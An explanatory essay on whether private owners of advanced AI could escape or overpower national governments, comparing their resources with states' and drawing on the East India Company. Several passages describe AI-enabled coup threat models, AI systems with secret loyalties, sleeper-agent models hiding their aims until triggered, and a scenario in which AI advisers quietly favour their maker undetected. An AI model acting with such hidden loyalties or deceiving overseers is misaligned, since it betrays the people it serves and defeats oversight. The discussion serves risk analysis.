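# Could private owners of advanced AI escape or overpower national governments?

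## What would it mean for a private actor to escape or overpower a state?

Governments can tax and regulate the private companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), search their offices and arrest their executives. Some researchers think that a very rich person, or the few people in control of a leading AI company, could use advanced AI to get beyond the reach of national governments, or even to take a government's place. The subject here is people who deliberately use obedient AI to gain power, which is a separate problem from AI systems that might act against everyone's wishes.

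Political scientists use the term "non-state actor" for any person or organisation other than a government, such as a company, an armed group or a rich individual. A super-individual is one person whose wealth, technology or control of an organisation gives them powers that normally only states hold. An AI owner is a person or small group with effective control of a company that builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, including unreleased systems that the company uses internally. The term therefore includes a founder who picks the directors while holding only a few per cent of the stock, but not a pension fund that holds more and has no say in the company.

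### Why states depend on people

The usual definition of a state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (published in 1919). Weber defines a state by its means rather than its purpose. A state successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate physical force within its territory, and others may use force only as far as the state allows. A billionaire's armed guards therefore do not weaken the monopoly as long as they carry their weapons under a licence that the state can withdraw. The monopoly fails when someone uses force without permission and the state cannot stop them.

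Weber also described what keeps a state going, which matters more for AI. To stay in power, a ruler needs a staff that obeys and the material goods that violence and administration require. The staff obey partly because they regard the ruler as legitimate and partly for pay and social honour. Weber thought the fear of losing that pay and honour ultimately bound them to the ruler. In his account, modern states grew as monarchs stripped other power-holders of their own arms, offices and revenues. A colonel today does not own the regiment's tanks, but the tanks still need crews to drive them, so even a ruler who formally commands everything depends on the cooperation of many people.

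Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the same point that even dictators rely on others. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can stall or leak. The study argues that mature democracies rarely face even an attempted military coup because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. Governments also depend on taxpayers. *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that healthy and contented people produce more, pay more tax and rebel less, which gives a government a selfish reason to look after them. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, adds that heads of state have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and that company leaders have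 similarly needed boards and executives.

The core claim about AI is that machines able to replace all these people would remove the dependence on them. That would remove a restraint on a president and give a private actor the large, obedient workforce that private actors have always lacked. Large undertakings have so far required many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run, by 80,000 Hours' count. Anyone who tried to raise a private force on that scale would have to recruit people who might refuse, resign or call the police. AI systems and robots that did the same work on one person's orders would not need persuading.

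Even if such machines exist and can replace a company's own staff, the government still has soldiers and police officers who can raid the company. For the owner to escape or overpower the state, the machines would also have to obey the owner rather than the law or a regulator. The owner would also still need the material goods Weber described. AI runs on compute, the computing capacity used to train and operate it, and compute requires buildings, chips and power lines that stand in some state's territory.

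### Earlier versions of the idea

People predicted private rivals to the state well before modern AI. In 1997 James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of the London *Times*, published *The Sovereign Individual*. They argued that each stage of society organises and controls violence in its own way, and that information societies would sharply reduce the returns to violence, partly because activity in cyberspace has no fixed location. They expected governments to find income tax harder to collect as wealth moved into digital money. The economist Glen Weyl wrote in a hostile review, *Sovereign Nonsense* (2022), that few people in ordinary intellectual circles read the book but that it had exceptional influence in the technology world. The investor Peter Thiel wrote a preface for the 2020 reprint.

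That book's mechanism is nearly the opposite of the one in the AI debate. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected large-scale force to matter less, while Forethought's researchers expect it to matter as much as ever and to become available to people who could never have commanded it before.

The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman described a different kind of private power in *The Super-Story* (2002). He argued that cheap communication and open borders let "super-empowered individuals" act on the world stage without going through a state. One of his examples was Osama bin Laden, at whom the United States fired 75 cruise missiles on one day in 1998, as though he were a country. Another was Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for helping to build, largely by e-mail, the coalition behind a landmine-ban treaty that Russia, China and the United States all opposed. Both still depended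 on states. Williams succeeded because nearly 120 governments endorsed the treaty, and bin Laden's bases were in a country whose rulers tolerated him.

The version closest to the present debate came from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that the largest technology firms hold a form of sovereignty over digital space. He called the resulting world "technopolar". His main example, in a summary titled *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, payment companies cut him off, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. The firms acted on their own initiative, while Congress and the courts, in Bremmer's view, were powerless. Unlike older corporate giants such as the East India Company, which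 had worked in physical space and through governments, these firms made the rules in a space they had built.

The example supports less than that, because closing an account is not force, and police and courts arrested and jailed the rioters. Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, made the general objection in a reply excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). He argued that firms enjoy limited liability and legal personhood because governments grant them, and that the Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not get chips because a government had blocked the sales. Bremmer had conceded much of this. He wrote that servers, money and staff are physical and sit in territory that states control, which gives states leverage, but he doubted whether they would use it. *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order* (2026), which still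 uses the word "technopolar", suggests that governments hesitate because they count on these same firms for economic growth and national security.

### Four degrees of success

"Escaping" and "overpowering" cover outcomes that have little in common, and it helps to separate four of them.

Evasion means avoiding a state's rules. A developer that dislikes one country's AI law can move to a jurisdiction with a weaker one. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists this tactic among the ways companies erode state power. The first state keeps all its powers at home, and the company now answers to a different state.

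Leverage means getting a state to give way because it depends on you. After the Russian invasion of 2022, Ukraine relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend coverage to Crimea, which it wanted so that it could send sea drones against Russian ships. *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer's 2025 update of his argument for GZERO Media, reports that the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind. This kind of leverage is strongest over states with few alternatives. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal expects that AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or regulation.

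Capture means steering a state's decisions from within. Musk is again a clear example. He spent nearly $300 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024, and in early 2025 he held sweeping authority over the federal workforce while still running his companies. But that authority came from a president who could withdraw it. Bremmer saw Musk's role as part of a wider shift in which technology leaders who had once hoped to escape the state were now trying to take it over, partly because AI and other frontier technologies cannot reach full scale without state support.

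Overthrow means replacing the government. There is no real case involving an AI company. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a chief executive whose company faces a forced break-up uses drones against key officials and declares himself acting head of state.

Evidence for a lower degree is not evidence for a higher one, because the four degrees draw on different resources. A company can relocate with good lawyers and no soldiers. Musk's refusal over Crimea worked because Ukraine had no other network of the kind, which doesn't show that SpaceX could hold its launch sites against the US Army. Capture even depends on a working state, since a captured ministry is useful only if people still obey it. Singh and Reuel cite a 2023 paper by Coroado that makes a similar distinction, concluding that big technology companies are unlikely to replace states but that their wealth may let them "capture,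 subdue or, at times, ignore" political power. A lower degree can prepare the way for a higher one, but anyone who argues that it will has to show how, and examples of rich people getting their way are not enough.

### What advanced AI is supposed to change

Arguments for the higher degrees rely partly on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does the work of improving AI and progress becomes much faster than before because each better system helps build the next. In an interview in ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson says this might compress decades of technological development into years. It matters for private power because it could change the capability lead, the distance between one developer's best AI and its rivals'. A company that enters this feedback loop a few months early could pull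 far ahead, or its competitors could start loops of their own and catch up.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the strongest AI, or use it without restrictions. It can arise between companies, when one has much better systems than the rest, and inside a company, when executives keep the best system for themselves. Forethought noted in 2025 that developers already ran models internally for months before releasing them. A delay of a few months matters little when progress is slow, but it could create an enormous gap in capability during an intelligence explosion.

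A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its official user. Unlike a human spy, a compromised system can help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. Researchers have demonstrated the basic phenomenon by training "sleeper agent" models that conceal their aims until a trigger appears. As of April 2025, though, Forethought judged such deception crude and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed. The worry is about later systems, which might do the tampering themselves and which outside auditors might understand less well than the company does.

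The Forethought study defines an AI-enabled coup as an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that uses AI in place of the many human supporters earlier plotters needed. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can also do physical work through robots. It estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or even billions of copies, if each needs no more computation than a human brain. It does not assume that only one company leads, that the target is a democracy, or that anyone has solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. The study derives three risk factors from this scenario. AI workforces in governments, armies or companies could be openly loyal to the person in charge, AI systems could have secret loyalties,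 and a few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities that make a coup possible. Open and secret loyalties become dangerous mainly once institutions such as the army deploy the systems, but exclusive access could matter even without such deployment. The study also counts heads of state and generals among the likely plotters, so its overall alarm about coups covers more than the danger from companies.

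### What a scenario can establish

Nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup, so much of the writing on the subject consists of scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is a typical example. Its five scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one actor dominates, and each has two endings. In one ending, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them; in another, AI settles down as a useful and widely shared tool. The scenarios are meant to test policies against very different futures, and their numbers are intended as "directional insights rather than precise predictions".

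80,000 Hours describes a "very stylised" scenario about an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds AI that does AI research as well as human scientists. The US government merges the country's AI projects under one council, gives Apex three of the nine seats, and has it supply the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The council's systems quietly favour Apex, and less advanced models cannot detect the bias. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize control outright but no longer need to. A scenario this specific shows which steps the outcome requires, so a sceptic can question each one. For example, they might ask why a government would hand its security systems to the company it is meant to oversee, and whether no rival would have a model good enough to detect the tampering.

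A scenario cannot show that its steps will happen. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, because each added step must also happen. Suppose a story has six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. A reader might find every step plausible, yet the whole story has a probability of 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. At 50 per cent a step, it falls below 2 per cent. However, several different stories can end in a takeover, and Forethought says that its own paths are not exhaustive. The chance of a takeover by some route is therefore at least as high as the chance of the most likely single story, and possibly much higher.

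## What resources do AI owners command compared with states?

Elon Musk, the richest person in the world, controls SpaceX, which in February 2026 took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models. On 3 December 2026 the Bloomberg index put his fortune at $902 billion, according to TASS's *Musk’s wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026). Forbes had it at $890 billion two days earlier, and Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026) gives $2.8 trillion for the ten richest people together. In March, the Forbes estimate for Musk was $830 billion (Mother Jones, 2026).

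### What a fortune can pay for

The income from such a fortune is a fairer match for a country's gross domestic product (GDP) than the fortune itself, because GDP measures only what the country produces in a year. At a return of 5 per cent, $902 billion yields about $45 billion a year, which is close to the output of Estonia. Journalists often rank the whole fortune among national economies instead, which is misleading. Nairametrics' *Elon Musk closes 2025 with a $726 billion fortune* (2026) placed Musk 23rd in the world, ahead of Belgium, Ireland, Argentina and Sweden, by comparing everything he owned at the end of 2025 with each country's output for a single year.

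Musk's fortune has lately grown much faster than 5 per cent, nearly doubling in a year from $461.7 billion in December 2025. But that gain came from rising share prices, which can also fall. His fortune passed $1 trillion on 12 June 2026, when SpaceX shares began trading, and was back at $957 billion by 24 June. It passed $1 trillion again in October and fell back again. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, lost $44 billion on paper in November. Tax revenue is far steadier. US federal receipts rose 3 per cent in the 2026 fiscal year, to $5.40 trillion.

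The other problem is that the headline figure multiplies the latest share price by all the shares a person holds, although only a small part of a company's stock changes hands at that price. A founder selling a very large block has to find buyers at lower and lower prices, and those buyers will wonder why the founder is selling. The record for a company's first sale of shares to the public gives some sense of how much the market can absorb. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set it in November 2026 by raising $81.3 billion, as The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports. To turn his headline fortune into cash, Musk would have to find buyers for eleven times that amount.

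His $902 billion fortune would cover about 6.3 weeks of US government spending. WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026) puts that spending at $7.40 trillion in the year to 30 September 2026, or about $142 billion a week. His fortune would not quite cover a year of US defence spending, which Infostart's *2 000 000 000 000 dollár* (2026) puts at $917 billion.

Musk has said that less than 0.1 per cent of his wealth is cash, which would be under $1 billion, or roughly an hour of federal spending. He can raise far more by selling shares or borrowing against them. Hollywood Life's *Who Is the Richest Man in the World?* (2026) reports that he sold about $40 billion of Tesla stock around the time he bought Twitter in 2022, which equals two days of federal spending. David Kirsch of the University of Maryland, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk on course to become world's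 first trillionaire* (2026), thought that the actual assets behind an $800 billion estimate of Musk's wealth might be worth a third of that. If a gradual sale would also bring in roughly a third of his estimated wealth, Musk could raise about $300 billion over some years, enough to cover two weeks of federal spending.

Selling shares also reduces his control, because he loses the votes attached to them. An open fight with the US government would probably push the share price down when he needed the money. A reasonable guess is that he could spend tens of billions of dollars in a year if he had to, but a few hundred billion only slowly and if the share price held up. Mother Jones calculated that his fortune could pay the average salary of every US public school teacher for three years, or fund USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, for 24 years. These comparisons rightly measure his fortune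 in years of spending, but they assume that he could turn all of it into cash.

### What the companies earn and spend

An owner who controls a company can direct its budget without selling shares, so the company's money matters more here than the owner's personal wealth. The specialist AI developers are still small compared with a large state. OpenAI told investors in the autumn of 2026 that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, The Paypers reports. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. SpaceX earned $18.67 billion in 2025 and lost $4.9 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Each company's revenue is about 1 per cent of the US Treasury's, or less.

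The older technology companies are much bigger. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) puts the combined third-quarter revenue of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX at $645 billion. At that rate, their annual revenue would equal nearly half of US federal receipts. Revenue is a poor equivalent of tax, though, because companies have to pay to produce the goods and services they provide in return for it. The seven firms' combined profit for the quarter was $142 billion.

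Rose Hadshar, one of the Forethought researchers, has observed that no company's revenue reaches even 1 per cent of world output. World output is well over $100 trillion a year, so 1 per cent is more than $1 trillion. The seven firms' combined revenue equals a little over 2 per cent. This comparison overstates their share, because GDP counts only the value each producer adds, while revenue also includes what a company pays its suppliers. However, another year of growth like its last would raise Anthropic's revenue to about $800 billion a year, though few US companies have had even one such year.

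Private money comes closest to the scale of a great power in investment. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year before, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the year, about four-fifths of US defence spending. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) lists four more builders of data centres, including SpaceX at $85.6 billion. The total for all eight is roughly $970 billion, more than the US spends on defence, although their financial years don't cover quite the same months.

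No one controls that total, however. The eight companies are rivals or one another's customers, and the largest single budget, Amazon's, is $220 billion. They also depend on outside funding. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in during the third quarter, after a surplus of $36.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. LaC News24 reports that five of the big companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Investors can lose patience quickly, as when Alphabet's market value fell by about half a trillion dollars after its October results. The US government borrows far more, with a deficit of $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, but its lenders know that it can raise taxes to repay them.

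Research budgets give the most striking comparison, but it also needs the most care. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in February 2026 that the private sector plausibly now spends more on building and scaling advanced AI than almost any country spends on military research and development. The figures above make that easy to believe, but the comparison is between a whole industry and one country at a time, and "scaling" includes data centres, which are closer to factories than to research. The United States may also be an exception, since the Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing is well over $100 billion a year. The gap is clear in civilian AI research, where Segal puts US government funding outside defence at $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024.

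### Compute, satellites, people and weapons

In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent, according to Segal. These national shares include both public and private machines, but companies have built most of the American ones. Anthropic alone pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, Axios reports. The US government's $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research would not cover three months of that contract. But AI owners don't necessarily own their compute, and Anthropic runs part of its work on machines that belong to Musk, a direct competitor. It plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres, according to Fortune (2026). Until it does, its suppliers have power over it that they would not have over an army with its own bases.

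Space is the one field where a private company is ahead of every state. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the company has launched more than 80 per cent of the mass sent into orbit worldwide each year since 2023. It had about 9,600 Starlink satellites in orbit in March 2026 and 10.3 million subscribers across 164 countries and other markets. Unlike money, this capacity has no substitute that a rival can buy at short notice, and it has already given Musk influence over a war. However, much of the mass SpaceX launches belongs to customers, and the company runs a separate satellite network, Starshield, for governments. The US government is therefore a customer of SpaceX as well as a potential target of its power.

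According to Segal, the leading AI companies hold most of the expertise needed to build frontier models and most of the knowledge of their weaknesses, and they understand the technology better than their regulators do. This advantage depends on employees who can leave. Amazon has 1.5 million staff, more than the roughly 1.3 million Americans on active military duty. But soldiers have sworn to obey orders and can be imprisoned for refusing, while a company's employees can quit if they are told to attack a government.

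AI owners command almost no armed force compared with states. Anthropic spent $2.75 million in a year on guarding its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta spent several times that on Mark Zuckerberg. US defence spending is more than 300,000 times what Anthropic spent.

| Resource | Private side | State side | Private : state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Musk's fortune: $902bn, once | US defence spending: $917bn, every year | Different units |
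| Income | OpenAI's revenue: $50bn a year | US federal receipts: $5.40tn a year | 1 : 108 |
| Investment | Four largest data-centre builders: $720–740bn in 2026 | US defence spending: $917bn | 4 : 5 |
| AI research | US private AI investment: over $109bn (2024) | US non-defence AI research: $3.3bn (2025) | 33 : 1 |
| Compute | Anthropic's payments to SpaceX: $15bn a year | US non-defence AI research, with any compute it pays for: $3.3bn | 4.5 : 1 |
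| Launch capacity | SpaceX: over 80% of mass to orbit | All other launchers, public and private: under 20% | More than 4 : 1 |
| People | Amazon: 1.5m employees | US active-duty forces: about 1.3m | About even |
| Armed force | Guarding Anthropic's chief executive: $2.75m a year | US defence spending: $917bn a year | 1 : 330,000 |

Private AI owners have more of the resources needed to build AI and reach orbit than the state does, but far less power to coerce. To overpower a state like this one, an owner would have to use AI to turn those resources into coercive power.

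### The same companies beside smaller states

The United States is the hardest state for a private owner to challenge, and AI owners' resources are much larger relative to those of smaller states. Belgium, a middle-sized country, produces about $700 billion a year. Its government spends perhaps $380 billion, including roughly $14 billion on defence. Amazon's investment budget is more than half of the Belgian government's total spending. Anthropic's revenue for one quarter is larger than Belgium's annual defence budget, and the $40 billion that Musk raised from Tesla stock would cover that budget for nearly three years.

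Estonia has 1.4 million people and an annual economic output of a little under $50 billion. SpaceX will invest well over that amount in 2026, and Anthropic's payments to SpaceX are roughly three-quarters of the Estonian government's budget. In a commercial dispute with a country this size, such a company could afford to lose the entire market, but the country might not be able to do without the service.

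An AI company can be much larger than a small state financially, but it has no comparable armed force. Estonia has a small professional army and tens of thousands of reservists, and it belongs to NATO. No AI company has the means to take a single Estonian town by force. Such a company can therefore put great pressure on a small state but can't govern it. The state can do little to a company whose offices and data centres are all in other countries. In most cases, the American government is the one that could seize them, and it is also the one the companies are least able to resist.

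### How much of this belongs to the leader?

All these comparisons treat a company as if it were one person. Whether its leader can use its resources as he likes depends first on who can dismiss him, and shareholder votes usually decide that. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, but many technology companies also issue a second class of share with ten votes each. If ten of a company's 100 shares are of this second class, whoever holds those ten has 100 votes against everyone else's 90, while owning only a tenth of the company.

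SpaceX is the extreme case of owner control. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira 2026) reports that after the company's June 2026 listing, Musk had a claim on about 42 per cent of its profits and more than 80 per cent of the votes. The filing in May had put his share of the votes at 85.1 per cent, because he held nearly all the shares that carry ten votes each (investingLive 2026). Those shares elect a majority of the board, and only their holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. A group of large investors complained in a letter that he could therefore lose his job only by voting against himself (Fortune 2026).

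Musk has less control at Tesla, where every share has one vote. A pay deal that shareholders approved in November 2025 would raise his stake to about 25 per cent if the company meets its targets. He told investors why he wanted a larger stake: "I just don't feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted". By "army" he loosely meant a large number of commercial robots, but the remark shows that at least one AI owner has thought about what he could lose in a shareholder vote.

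Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, according to Benzinga, so other shareholders cannot outvote him. For years, activist shareholders raised concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. His voting control did not prevent Meta from having to pay. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Alphabet also has ten-vote shares, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes between them, so neither can decide a vote alone, and a hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, runs the company.

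No other large company divides control the way Anthropic does. Under the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Founder LLC holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The LLC's members are seven of Anthropic's founders, with one vote each, so any four can direct the share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The seven own only about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $150 billion at the listing price. Each also has 1.6 per cent of the votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the seven together would cast about 61 per cent.

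A second special share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. It lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and has to act through the directors it appoints, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Amodei's formal position is therefore much weaker than Musk's. He needs three of the other six founders to win a shareholder vote with the founders' share, and even then the trust's directors could remove him. But the founders are a close group. One is his sister Daniela, the company's president, who also sits on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Needing four people to agree is only a modest obstacle if the danger is a small group rather than one man.

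OpenAI's leader has no controlling block of shares. The company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit, and a non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors. The Harvard law scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter doubt that guardians of this sort remain effective. According to Fortune's (2026) report on their paper, only three companies have ever given such guardians power over investors: one failed spectacularly, OpenAI has had a meltdown, and Anthropic had yet to be tested by the stock market. None of the three is a clear success, though three cases are too few to establish much.

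A leader's share of the votes may also matter less than it seems. Adams and Ferreira studied 3,290 American companies that went public between 2000 and 2025 and found no evidence that chief executives stay longer where shares have unequal votes. They did not try to show what causes this pattern, and few of their companies have a founder with four-fifths of the votes. Still, the result suggests that other people can force a leader out without outvoting him. A leader can also survive being voted out, as Sam Altman did in 2023 when OpenAI's directors removed him and he returned within days.

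### Who can refuse the leader

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The directors had the formal power to do so. They had no duty to make money for investors, an arrangement Altman had helped design. Within five days he was back in his job, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from venture capitalists, staff who held valuable shares, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Nearly all the employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the board would have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff.

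The episode, which people cite as proof that boards cannot restrain AI leaders, is at least as good as evidence of the power of staff. The staff happened to side with Altman, but the same threat would have worked against him if he had given an order they found intolerable, such as sabotaging a government system. Training and running a frontier model takes many specialists. Any serious abuse would require several of them to take part, and many more might notice it. They have attractive offers elsewhere, so they would lose less by refusing an order than a junior official in a dictatorship would.

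Anthropic's listing is expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. People with that much at stake may hesitate to report something that would sink the share price. But a coup attempt would sink it too, so they also have a strong reason to stop one.

If AI systems could have done the staff's work during OpenAI's five-day leadership crisis in November 2023, a walkout would not have left OpenAI without a workforce, and Microsoft would have gained little by hiring the people who left. The outcome would have depended on who could give the AI systems instructions. With that access, the directors could have kept Altman out and carried on without him, or Altman could have ignored both the directors and the staff. Replacing employees with AI therefore shifts power from them to whoever controls the systems, who may not be the person with the most votes.

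This can happen without anyone planning it, since companies have commercial reasons to cut their payrolls. Microsoft has offered voluntary departures to about 60,000 workers to save money, according to Finance.ua. A company also would not have to replace everyone. The check weakens once the leader can find enough willing people for the few remaining jobs, and selecting 20 people for loyalty is much easier than selecting thousands.

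Investors would keep their hold over an AI company's leader for longer than employees would. A company that spends more than it earns has to go back to its investors for money, and they can demand a new chief executive before providing it. Some companies already depend on investors much less than others. Microsoft, for example, had $18.6 billion left over in the third quarter of 2026 after paying for its data centres. If an AI company had profits on that scale and few employees, its leader would have little to fear from either group refusing him. The directors could still vote him out if the company's share structure allowed it. But if he kept control of the AI systems and refused to leave, they would have to ask a court, and ultimately the police, to remove him.

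## Have companies or rich individuals overpowered states before?

Private companies have conquered states, and an American banana dealer once paid for the overthrow of a government. States have also broken up giant companies and jailed their owners. A few famous cases can show the conditions under which the private side has won, but not how often it wins, because no one has a full list of such contests.

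### The East India Company

In 1600 Queen Elizabeth I granted 218 London merchants a charter and a 15-year monopoly on English trade with the East. They formed the East India Company, a joint-stock company that could sell tradeable shares to any number of investors and so raise much more money than a family partnership. The historian William Dalrymple notes in Open's *The First Predator* that the charter let the company wage war, though it did not mention ruling territory.

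For well over a century the Company could do little with that right against the Mughal Empire, whose emperor ruled about 100 million people. It tried in the 1680s, lost, and had to pay an indemnity and beg the emperor's pardon. Its chance came after 1739, when the Persian ruler Nadir Shah invaded India and carried off the treasure that had financed Mughal power. The empire broke up into competing states, and the Company began training Indian soldiers in European methods. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 Company troops beat an army of nearly 40,000, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*.

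The defeated emperor, Shah Alam, signed away the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces in August 1765, which let the Company tax conquered people to fund its next conquests. Within a few years, 250 of its clerks, backed by 20,000 Indian soldiers, effectively ruled Bengal. The Company raised taxes there during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people and perhaps as many as 10 million, according to Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026). By 1803, when the Company captured Delhi, 47 years after its first serious conquests, its army had grown to about 260,000 men, twice the size of the British army according to Open.

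The Company had help. In Dalrymple's view, its victory at Plassey in 1757 owed more to bribes and treachery than to fighting. The British government spent heavily on naval and military operations to protect the Company's gains and lent it regiments when needed. The Company was also lucky. A book review published by the Lowy Institute suggests that Hyderabad, the Marathas and Mysore could have defeated it completely around 1780 if their alliance had held.

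### The Company and its own government

In Britain the Company relied on influence. At one time customs duties on its imports supplied a tenth of the British treasury's revenue, and the government largely left it alone while the profits lasted. Many members of Parliament (MPs) also owned its shares. Dalrymple put the proportion at nearly a quarter in an article in Open, and later at about 40 per cent in a *New York Times* essay of August 2026, which Common Dreams reported. The figures may refer to different years. These MPs had a personal reason to vote for the Company, and Parliament did uphold its claim that it, not the Crown, held the right to tax Bengal.

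But owning shares is a weak form of capture, because shareholders mostly want dividends and may agree on nothing else. *The policy-makers* (Bowen, 2009) found that only 19 of the MPs elected in 1768 had ever been to India, and seven of those were East India Company directors. By the late 1780s about 45 MPs were "nabobs", men who had come home rich from the Company's service. But *The East India Company and Religion, 1698-1858* notes that they never acted as a single interest group, which limited their effect on laws about India.

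Despite that influence, the Company lost its independence once it ran out of money. Famine and plunder cut its revenue from Bengal, and in 1772 it owed £1.5 million in debts and £1 million in unpaid tax. The government rescued it in 1773 in return for the right to regulate it. In 1784 a government Board of Control began supervising its rule in India. According to The Victorian Web, an Act of 1833 left the Company governing only as trustee for the Crown. Banglapedia's *India Act, 1858* describes it as a shadow of its former self by 1853.

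In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled against their British officers, and civilians and local rulers joined them. Britain put down the rebellion and then abolished Company rule. The first section of the 1858 *Government of India Act* (reproduced by The Statutes Project) transferred all the Company's territories and powers of government to Queen Victoria. The Crown also took over the Company's army.

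Dalrymple concludes from this that "states can master corporations", even those with private armies. The evidence supports him, though the Company had already been under government supervision for more than 70 years when Britain abolished it in 1858. The British state took 85 years to go from its first serious regulation of the Company to full control, and it then kept India for itself.

The East India Company never turned its army on Britain. The army was several months away by sea, and its British officers had families and property at home. The directors and most of the shareholders lived within easy reach of the London courts. An American AI owner is similarly within reach of the US government, but when dealing with a small foreign state, its position might be closer to the Company's in India.

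### Why company-states rose and fell

*Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) compares the East India Company with other "company-states", businesses that had private shareholders but also held powers such as making war, collecting taxes and running criminal courts. In the seventeenth century the Dutch East India Company had the strongest navy between East Africa and the Americas. The Hudson's Bay Company ruled a large part of what is now Canada.

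Company-states could even beat a European state if they fought it far from Europe. The Dutch East India Company took Malacca, Ceylon and other strongholds from Portugal. The Dutch West India Company held half of Brazil for more than 20 years, until quarrels among its directors and shareholders helped the Portuguese recover it. But none of these companies threatened Lisbon, and their charters came from governments that wanted them to succeed. The Hudson's Bay Company also needed permission to fight a European power, though not to fight indigenous peoples.

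Phillips and Sharman attribute the companies' success mainly to distance and to the weakness of European governments. Kings could not afford fleets on the other side of the world or control the officials they sent there. Companies could raise long-term capital, and they gave their employees a personal stake in the profits. The East India Company let its staff trade for their own profit, while the Hudson's Bay Company paid bonuses and opened its employees' letters.

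The same study attributes the decline to two changes. Ruling large populations and fighting land wars came to cost more than the companies earned, and the Dutch East India Company was bankrupt by 1800. Meanwhile, European states built professional civil services and learned to project force across oceans, so they no longer needed the companies. When governments tried to revive the model in Africa and the Pacific in the late nineteenth century, the new companies either collapsed within a few years or survived but lost money.

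This explanation suggests that company-states existed because governments found them useful, and lost their powers when governments could do the job better. AI companies are useful to governments now because they have skills and machines that governments lack, as company-states once had ships and capital. However, governments had a century or more to catch up with the company-states.

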